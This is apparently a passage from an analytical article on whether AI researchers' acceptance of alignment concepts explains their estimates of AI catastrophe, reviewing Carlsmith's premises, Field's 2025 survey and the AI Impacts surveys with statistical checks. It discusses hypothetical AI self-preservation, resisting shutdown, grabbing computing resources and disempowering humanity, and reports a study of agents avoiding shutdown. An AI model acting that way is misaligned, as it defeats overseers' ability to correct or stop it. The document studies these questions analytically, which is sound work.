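# Acceptance of core alignment concepts and AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe

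## The concepts, the estimates and the claimed link

A catastrophe estimate, informally called "P(doom)", is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent outcome. AI researchers' estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put his at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, considers the probability effectively zero.

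One proposed explanation for why some AI researchers doubt catastrophe is that they have not encountered the arguments for it. Most of the case for catastrophe rests on two ideas, the value alignment problem ("alignment problem" for short) and instrumental convergence. Some surveys suggest that researchers who know and accept these ideas are more worried than those who do not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. Without the "may", the strongest form of this claim is that researchers doubt catastrophe mainly because they have not encountered the arguments. Establishing this would require showing that doubters are unfamiliar with the arguments and that most of them would change their minds after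 hearing them.

Some AI researchers, in turn, attribute concerns about AI risk to ignorance of the field. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 74 who described the most important misunderstanding, 13 said that people underestimate how far off human-level general AI is at the present rate of progress, and 11 said that people wrongly expect AI to control humans or come into conflict with them. The second complaint is more or less a rejection of the argument from instrumental convergence, which other researchers think the sceptics have missed.

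### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what humans want. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they usually train a system on some measurable stand-in, and the system can do well on the stand-in without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which increased its reward but left the tomatoes unwatered.

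Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The standard statement of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The AI need not value its own survival, but being switched off halfway would leave the count unfinished, so it has a reason to prevent that. The same would be true if its goal were to calculate the digits of pi.

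Neither idea alone is enough to predict catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an AI system on an electrical grid that its designers meant to supply two towns but that supplies only one during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and quite possibly harmful, but it does not threaten humanity's future. It might if the system also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect those extra steps, because computing power and continued operation are useful even for a wrong goal, and people who want to correct that goal are an obstacle to it.

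Even together, the two ideas need several more premises. Carlsmith set out six, all with a 2070 deadline, and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
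| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek such power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Correction fails, and the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

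The product is about 5%, though in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He thinks correction could succeed, since early accidents might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But these responses might not be enough, for instance if capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if safe methods cost so much that careful developers fall behind careless ones.

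The alignment problem and instrumental convergence bear mainly on the third and fourth premises. Suppose a researcher fully accepts both ideas, sets those two premises to 100% and keeps the rest of the figures. The product is then about 20%. If a second researcher does the same but gives only 10% to capable systems arriving by 2070 and 10% to correction failing, the product is below 1%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the core concepts and still differ by a factor of about 26 in their estimates. Other things being equal, accepting the concepts should raise a researcher's estimate, but the estimate also depends heavily on the other premises.

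It also matters which version of instrumental convergence a person accepts. The philosopher Thorstad distinguishes three. The mildest is only that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger version, that many agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that neither the informal case nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish the strongest version.

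He argues, in part, that modern language models understand human instructions too well to make tomato-style mistakes on a grand scale. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is rather thin evidence, since what a model writes in conversation may not match what it does with tools and a task to finish. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI agents worked in realistic file systems with written policies and were checked for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The agents broke instructions for instrumental reasons relatively rarely, and not necessarily because they were planning strategically against human interests. The middle version therefore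 has some support in present systems, but the catastrophic version remains unproven.

Thorstad is also a partial counterexample to the strong claim about researchers. He knows the literature in detail and is unconvinced, which shows that someone can know the arguments well and still disagree. But one person cannot refute a claim about what *mainly* explains doubt.

### What a survey can ask about an idea

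Researchers also use two other terms when they measure knowledge of AI safety. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot easily check. Coherent extrapolated volition comes from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper of that name. It is the proposal that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

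Scalable oversight is a research area and coherent extrapolated volition is a design goal, so neither is a claim about how likely catastrophe is. Someone can know both terms well and still think the danger negligible. People who know a term may also understand it differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human supervision during training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform humans at most of the skills a task requires. The newer definition is much closer to the worry about losing control than the older one, which could describe an ordinary labelling budget.

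For any of these ideas, a survey can measure whether the respondent

- knows the term,
- accepts the claim behind it,
- thinks the problem important,
- thinks it worth working on now.

People easily confuse familiarity, endorsement and research priorities, but one person's answers on the three can differ. Suppose a computer vision researcher, Dr Lind, has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". When a colleague explains that a system with almost any goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off, she says this is obviously true. She thinks the problem would be very important if anyone built a system that could plan that well. But she expects such systems to look nothing like today's, so she sees little value in working on the problem now. A survey of familiarity would class her as uninformed, a survey of endorsement (agreement that an idea is true, or that it names an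 important problem) as convinced, and a survey of research priorities as a sceptic.

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked about some of these separately. It quoted a statement of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then asked whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is. Dr Lind could answer "very important" to the first question and "much less valuable" to the second without contradicting herself.

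### Estimates, correlations and causes

Catastrophe estimates have the same problem as the concepts, because the number depends on the outcome, the deadline and what the respondent is told to assume. AI Impacts told respondents to suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and had them divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Carlsmith's 5% accounts for the chance that sufficiently capable systems won't arrive before 2070, and it covers only catastrophes from AI systems seeking power. Dr Lind might answer 10% to the first question and 1% to the second without contradiction.

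The same person's estimate can also vary. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him. He wrote a long report on the question, so survey respondents who spend half a minute on it probably vary more. Such random variation tends to make a real link look weaker than it is.

The usual measure of such a link is the Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together along a straight line. If $x_i$ is a person's familiarity score and $y_i$ their catastrophe estimate, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, then

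$$r=\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator is positive when people with above-average familiarity also tend to give above-average estimates, and the denominator scales the result to fit between -1 and 1. The square of *r* is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. With an *r* of 0.3, familiarity would account for only 9% of the variation in estimates. That would be low for a factor that "mainly" explains doubt, although noisy measurement could make the connection look weaker than it is.

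A large *r* would not establish a causal link either, because familiarity could predict estimates without affecting them. Suppose a survey covers 180 general AI researchers and 20 safety researchers, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. On a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, half the general researchers score 0 and half score 2. Half of them put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and half at 8%. Among the safety researchers, half score 3 and half score 4, and half put the probability at 20% and half at 40%. If familiarity and estimates are unrelated within each group, *r* across all 200 people is still about 0.53.

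Profession is a confounder here because it influences both measures, which makes them correlate without either causing the other. Familiarity would still help predict who is worried, but teaching the terms to all 180 general researchers might not change any of their estimates.

### What could produce the link

The strong claim requires that learning the arguments changes minds. A researcher would read about the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, find the arguments persuasive and raise her estimate. If so, people randomly assigned to read the arguments should end up more worried than those assigned other reading, and the difference should last.

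Causation could also run in the opposite direction. Someone who already finds advanced AI alarming has a reason to read the literature and learn its terms, while someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to. A one-time survey cannot distinguish this from the literature persuading its readers, since in both cases the worried people are the ones who know the terms. Following the same researchers over time could help by showing whether the reading or the worry came first.

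A shared outlook or profession may also produce both. Safety researchers learn these terms as part of their job, and many presumably took the job because they were worried. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues, himself included, are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them". *Safetywashing* (2024) notes that scalable oversight had caught on among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, but had drawn limited engagement from the wider field. Knowing the term may therefore partly show whom a researcher works and talks with. If a shared outlook or profession explains most of the link, the link should be much weaker among safety researchers alone and among other researchers alone.

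Finally, the wording or order of the questions might produce the link. Respondents who have agreed that an argument for AI risk is important may feel some pressure to give a probability consistent with that answer. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which alone will make answers to two agreement questions correlate. And if one question is about a system that protects itself against shutdown and another is about losing control of AI, both may measure much the same belief. If the questions do produce the link, its size should change when survey designers reword or reorder them.

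## The 2025 survey of familiarity with safety concepts

Field's survey is the most direct evidence that AI experts who know the core alignment concepts take catastrophe more seriously. Its title includes "P(doom)", but the paper reports no probability of catastrophe. Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with certain statements, then checked whether the answers were correlated. The agreement ratings can't be converted into probabilities, because someone who strongly disagrees that catastrophic risks are overstated might put the probability of extinction at 2% or at 60%.

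### Respondents and questions

Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship at ERA, an AI research programme in Cambridge. He sent about 1,090 invitations and received 111 responses, a response rate of about 10%. The rate is an estimate because some people heard about the survey other than by email. Respondents needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work experience, which is a fairly low bar for an "expert". Even the academics, the most experienced group, had a median of only about five years in machine learning.

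Nearly 1,000 of the people Field invited did not answer. He acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. His sample also included safety researchers, who learn safety terms at work. Both points suggest that AI researchers in general know these terms less well than his respondents.

Field asked respondents to rate their familiarity with eight terms from 1 ("never heard of it") to 5 ("know it well"). Four came from AI safety: AI alignment, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. The other four came from ordinary machine learning and included Markov fields, a type of statistical model. Field could use these to check whether people who didn't know the safety terms simply knew less about AI. Because the ratings were self-reported, someone who had misunderstood a term could still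 score 5.

Respondents also rated nine statements on a five-point agreement scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field picked the objections to AI safety that he had found most common in interviews with AI researchers. Lightly paraphrased, the statements were:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, is too far away to be worth worrying about.
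- Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about.
- Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI.
- Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.
- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.
- We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly.
- Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.
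- Safety work slows progress and wastes time.
- Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only two of these mention catastrophic risks. Most of the others are beliefs that affect how plausible catastrophe seems, such as beliefs about whether people could switch off a badly behaved system.

### How many respondents knew the terms

In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The 21% are those who said they knew a fair amount about the term or knew it well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, and the remaining 16% or so fell in between.

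The abstract's claim that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence must be wrong. Field counts just 63% as unfamiliar with the term, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the 63% includes some who had heard the name.

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) repeats the mistake, giving 21% as the share who had heard of the term. It also reports that Field's paper has since passed peer review at the journal *AI and Ethics*, but the post's error makes it a weak source for this claim.

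The corrected figures still support Field's main point about familiarity. Most of these respondents knew little or nothing about a concept that is central to the case for catastrophe, and 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight. Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, but this matters less because someone can follow the whole argument for catastrophe without it. Many of them knew the machine learning terms well, so general ignorance of AI does not explain the gap.

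### How familiarity went with belief

Field measured the correlation between familiarity with three of the safety terms and agreement with five of the statements. A negative correlation means that people who were more familiar with a term tended to agree less with the statement.

| Statement | AI alignment | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | -0.11 | -0.18 | -0.19 |
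| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | -0.10 | -0.21 | -0.23 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs | -0.12 | -0.25 | -0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | -0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Most of the correlations are in the direction Field's explanation predicts. Respondents who knew more about scalable oversight or instrumental convergence were less likely to say the risks are overstated and less confident that people could always switch an AI off.

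The correlations are also small. Field highlights the *r* of -0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variance. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, someone in the half of respondents who knew the term better would fall in the half less dismissive of the risks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

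The figure is imprecise too. The usual way to find a margin of error for *r* is to convert it to a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\approx -0.234,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{108}}\approx 0.096$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to *r* gives a 95% interval of roughly -0.40 to -0.05. Familiarity and this belief could therefore share as much as 16% of their variance, or almost none.

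This assumes that all 111 people answered both questions, which they may not have done. In an appendix, Field reports correlations and p-values for other pairs of answers, which imply that about 82 people answered those questions. With 82 people, the interval for -0.23 would be about -0.43 to -0.01.

Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. With 111 respondents, a correlation must be about 0.19 or stronger, in either direction, to pass an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level (-0.19 just passes). Six of the 15 correlations in the table pass, whereas chance would produce about one on average. With 82 respondents, four pass. Field's chart also marks some weaker correlations as significant, including the 0.17, though they fail this test.

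Noisy answers probably hide part of the link. Field measured each belief and each kind of knowledge with a single question, and people answer such questions somewhat inconsistently. Suppose only 60% of the variation in each answer reflects stable differences between people. The correlation without the noise would then be

$$\frac{-0.23}{\sqrt{0.6\times 0.6}}\approx -0.38$$

and the shared variance would be about 15%. Even with this fairly generous correction, most of the variation in who thinks the risks overstated has nothing to do with who knows the term.

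The last row of the table fits Field's explanation least well. If learning the concepts made researchers worry, those who knew them should be more likely to agree that researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophic risks. The correlations are 0.09 for instrumental convergence, 0.06 for scalable oversight and -0.06 for AI alignment, none of them distinguishable from zero. One reason may be that 77% of respondents agreed with the statement (78% in the abstract), which left little disagreement for familiarity to predict. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can also easily agree with the statement, just as a civil engineer can think a bridge collapse very unlikely and still say that civil engineers should be concerned about collapses.

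Knowing the term "AI alignment" predicted almost nothing, possibly because nearly everyone in the field has some idea of what it means, including people who have never read the arguments. The other two terms are more specialised, and someone who knows them has probably spent time with the safety literature or the people who write it.

### Is the gap between the groups real?

Field also reports some results as percentages, which look more striking. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

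If all 111 people answered, the first group had only about 23 people who knew the term, and 29% of 23 is about seven. At the other group's rate it would have been nine or ten, a difference of two or three people.

A standard test compares the gap with the size of gap that chance would typically produce. The overall share who agreed was about 38.5%, so

$$\frac{0.41-0.29}{\sqrt{0.385\times 0.615\times\left(\frac{1}{23}+\frac{1}{88}\right)}}\approx\frac{0.12}{0.114}\approx 1.05$$

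If knowing the term made no difference, about 29% of surveys like this one would still show a gap at least as large. The 95% interval for agreement among people who know the term runs from 33 percentage points lower than among those who don't to 9 points higher. Splitting people into two groups discards information, so the correlation of -0.19, which uses all five points of both scales, is slightly better evidence. But the correlation is only just statistically significant with 111 respondents and is not significant with 82.

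The gap on switching AIs off is more convincing. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Since 58% were unfamiliar with the term, at most 42% knew it well. Even if just 20 people did, chance would produce a gap of 26 points only about 3% of the time. People who know the safety literature are therefore probably less confident that badly behaved AIs can always be turned off, at least among those who answered.

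### Knowing the term and accepting the claim

In Field's results, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, yet 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term. Because the two figures add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have agreed with the statement without being familiar with the term, like Dr Lind, who had never heard the phrase but thought the idea obviously true. The real overlap is probably much larger, since it would be as low as 14% only if everyone who was more familiar with the term also agreed with the statement.

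Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.17 with agreement that self-preservation drives will emerge, accounting for about 3% of the variance in agreement. Profession also made little difference. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on the five-point scale and academics 3.35, so both groups leaned towards agreement.

Researchers can accept the idea without knowing its name because it is not very hard to work out. Many have trained agents that exploited a badly chosen reward, and from that experience they can easily imagine an agent that avoids being switched off because it could not collect any reward afterwards. Others may have picked up the idea from fiction or the news without learning what philosophers call it.

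People who know the term can also reject the statement. Bostrom's sand-counting AI would avoid being switched off only so that it could finish its count, not because a drive to survive had emerged "spontaneously". Someone who knows his argument well might disagree with Field's statement for this reason, which would weaken the correlation even if they had no doubts about instrumental convergence.

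Field's definition of instrumental convergence matches the second-strongest of Thorstad's three versions, but the argument for catastrophe requires the strongest. A respondent could therefore know and accept the idea as Field defines it and still consistently think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

### Unfamiliarity or disagreement?

Field tentatively concludes that unfamiliarity explains more of the scepticism than disagreement does. Later in the paper he describes the correlation between unfamiliarity and low assessments of risk as strong, which is hard to justify when the largest correlation in the table is -0.30.

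His main evidence for this conclusion is that 77% of respondents think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. He takes this to mean that most experts don't fundamentally disagree with the safety literature and just haven't read much of it. But the figure also suggests that people can be concerned without knowing the literature. Since 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, the two groups must overlap by at least 40% of respondents, which means that at least 40 of every 63 people unfamiliar with the term agreed.

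The conclusion also makes a comparison, so testing it requires checking whether unfamiliarity or disagreement better predicts scepticism. Field's appendix allows this check for one kind of scepticism, the view that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

| Answer | Correlation with "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | -0.31 | 0.004 |
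| Self-preservation drives will emerge | -0.29 | 0.009 |
| Knows Markov fields | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs | 0.23 | 0.038 |
| Future AIs will be tools | 0.22 | 0.047 |
| Knows instrumental convergence | -0.14 | 0.22 |
| Knows AI alignment | -0.09 | 0.43 |

Respondents' beliefs about how AI works predicted this kind of scepticism better than their knowledge of safety terms did. Rejecting the claim about self-preservation drives was about twice as strongly linked to scepticism as not knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Some people agree with most statements, which tends to make correlations between agreement ratings more positive, but this can't explain the two strongest links between beliefs because both are negative.

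This comparison has two limits. The link with existing methods is nearly built in, because anyone who thinks current methods can produce AGI will naturally think AGI less remote. Also, with about 82 people, chance could produce the differences between these correlations. The data therefore do not show that disagreement matters more than unfamiliarity, though they lean that way, and they certainly do not show the reverse.

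Respondents who knew about Markov fields, a concept from ordinary machine learning, were *more* likely to think AGI too far away to worry about. But Field also reports that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning. If we infer that scepticism stems from ignorance because sceptics were less familiar with safety terms, we should also infer that concern stems from ignorance of machine learning, unless there is a reason to treat the two correlations differently. The second inference is close to a complaint some researchers made in the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

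In both cases, a more likely explanation is that people learn the vocabulary of their own part of the field, and that people in different parts have different views about the future. People trained in statistics may have started out in machine learning when progress was slower, or may work on problems where current systems still look limited. Either could persuade them that AGI is remote, though the training itself presumably does not.

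Some respondents' written comments also point to disagreement. Field asked what they thought was the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI, and another thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. The first comment is about whether sufficiently capable systems will arrive, which is the first of Carlsmith's premises. Reading about instrumental convergence would not settle that question. Field published only a selection of the comments, so they don't show how common such objections were among his respondents.

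If Field were right about the cause, learning about instrumental convergence would reduce the share of people who see future AIs as mere tools from 41% to 29%. Teaching it to every respondent would then lower the overall share from about 38.5% to 29%, so unfamiliarity would account for about a quarter of the belief.

The same calculation for scalable oversight and the off switch gives a much larger share. If learning the term reduced agreement that people can always turn AIs off from 41% to 15%, unfamiliarity would account for at least half of that agreement. This is the strongest support for Field's explanation in his data. But scalable oversight is a research area, and it includes no specific argument that switching an AI off would fail. It seems more likely that people who know the term have also encountered other arguments, or that they already doubted the off switch when they began studying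 the subject.

Instrumental convergence does contain such an argument, and familiarity with the concept had the strongest correlation with faith in the off switch in Field's chart, at -0.30. One would expect a strong link here if researchers were learning from the argument. But the correlation for scalable oversight was nearly as strong, at -0.25, and with a sample this small the difference between the two means very little.

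Field also asked respondents when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "as fast as possible" to "never". He reports that their answers' correlation with how seriously they took the risks was among the strongest in his data. Respondents' preferences might follow from their judgements about risk, or both might reflect a more general attitude to technology. Either way, the correlation does not look like mainly a result of unfamiliarity with safety terms. Field's own interpretation is partly similar, as he describes two broad outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. He also found no clear change in opinions after respondents read a short article about AI, although one would expect a change if they were sceptical mainly because they had not seen the arguments.

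His survey therefore supports a weaker claim than his conclusion. Among the experts who answered, those who knew specialised safety terms were somewhat less dismissive of the risks. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the doubt, but the results do not show that it is the main reason.

### Later surveys

Field put his full questionnaire online, along with correlation plots beyond those in the paper, so other researchers could repeat the survey fairly easily. No replication seems to have appeared. A useful one would need a larger sample, a short test of whether people understand the terms, and a question asking for a probability of catastrophe.

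Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. She concludes that they are not particularly concerned about an existential threat. This is consistent with Field's 77%, because someone can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still worry most about misinformation. But a list of researchers' worries cannot show whether those who know the safety literature worry about different things.

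*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a smaller survey, of the audience at a Harvard book talk rather than of AI researchers. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. They also reported how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments, from "nothing at all" to "expert level".

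Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys had a median estimate in the range of 40% to 60%. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between those estimates and prior exposure. If the strong claim about unfamiliarity is right, people who had heard little of the arguments should have started out more sceptical.

This is only weak evidence against the claim. With 89 people, a true correlation as strong as Field's -0.23 would fail to reach significance about four times in ten. Nearly half the audience had heard "a great deal" or considered themselves experts, and only one person had heard nothing, so there were few newcomers to compare them with. Attendees also reported their earlier exposure after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known. Most importantly, they had all chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone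 Dies*. People who had heard little about the arguments and thought the subject silly, whose doubt Field was trying to explain, would mostly have stayed at home.

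## The AI Impacts surveys on the alignment problem and extinction risk

Unlike Field, AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe. It has also asked what they think of a short argument about misaligned AI. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Almost all of the 2023 questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the surveys are fairly easy to compare.

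The 2023 wave is the largest, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported its results as a preprint. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in October 2025, adding more from the 2022 wave. The team offered respondents $50 and kept the invitations vague, so interest in AI safety probably influenced who answered less than it did in Field's survey. However, only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

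### The argument respondents read

The questions about the alignment problem begin with a passage from Stuart Russell's 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Russell sets aside the idea that machines might become conscious. What concerns him is a system that is very good at making decisions, where a "good" decision is one that scores well on some utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. He then makes two numbered points:

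1. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gain physical and computing resources, because these help it succeed at its task.

Russell adds that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a scheduling program designed only to keep buses punctual might have them skip every stop, because its objective doesn't include picking up passengers. He compares this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

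The first point is the alignment problem and the second is instrumental convergence. The remark about extreme values and the comparison with the genie are also about the alignment problem. AI Impacts then asks about "this argument" and "this problem" as a whole, so the answers don't show which of the two ideas a respondent accepted. A researcher who thinks instrumental convergence is nonsense could still call the problem very important because she has seen many systems exploit a badly chosen objective. Most of the passage is about bad objectives, so respondents probably didn't give the two ideas equal weight.

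Someone can agree with the whole passage without having to give a high estimate of catastrophe, because Russell's second point is roughly the middle of Thorstad's three versions of instrumental convergence, not the strongest. The first follow-up question is only whether the argument "points at an important problem", so even someone who thinks Russell exaggerates could say yes.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem a "very important problem" and another 13% put it "among the most important problems in the field". A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI (36% "harder" and 21% "much harder"). But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

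In the preprint, Grace and colleagues call the subject of these questions "the alignment problem". In the journal version, they call it Russell's description of "a key concern with highly advanced AI", which is more accurate because the passage contains both ideas.

### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked every respondent about five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and then asked one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. In 2023, about half got the general version of the direct question, a quarter got a version about losing control of AI, and a quarter got a version with a 100-year deadline.

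| Question | Answers in 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: probability of "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 38% |
| General: AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 51% |
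| Deadline: AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers to the loss-of-control question are too high to fit with the others. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot exceed the probability that AI advances cause extinction in any way at all. Yet the mean is 3.2 percentage points higher. With standard deviations of 26 and 23 points, the standard error of that difference is

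$$\sqrt{\frac{26^2}{661}+\frac{23^2}{1321}}\approx 1.2$$

so a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should otherwise have had much the same views. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome seem more likely.

Nearly the same people answered the five-outcome question and the three direct questions, but they gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average of 9% on the former, compared with an average of about 16.6% across the latter. A researcher's catastrophe estimate therefore depends a good deal on which question she gets. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the extinction question. An analyst studying whether these estimates are linked to endorsement of alignment concepts should compare people who answered the same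 version.

The published percentages put some limits on that link. Since 54% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, but only 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, at least 16% must have endorsed the problem but put that chance below 10%. That is about three in ten of those who endorsed it. Similarly, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so at least four in ten of those who endorsed the problem must have thought so too. Both calculations assume that those who answered the Russell questions resembled the rest, as they should if AI Impacts chose them at random. These are the smallest overlaps the percentages allow, so the real ones are probably larger.

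Respondents could also take the risk seriously while thinking that other people misunderstand it. In 2023, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely, so at least 13% must have held both views.

### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected its most recent survey responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. The team analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

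On the general question, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the same median of 10% and the same number of answers, 1,489.

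A small shift in responses can double the median. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until slightly more than half of respondents give 10% or more, and then jump to 10%. In the 2023 results, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general question, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%.

Across the three questions combined, about 47% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. This increase is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size, provided that AI Impacts divided respondents among the questions in similar proportions both times. But the rises of about four percentage points in that share and less than two points in the mean describe the change better than the median does. The lower response rate might account for some of the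 increase.

### Did endorsement and estimates rise together?

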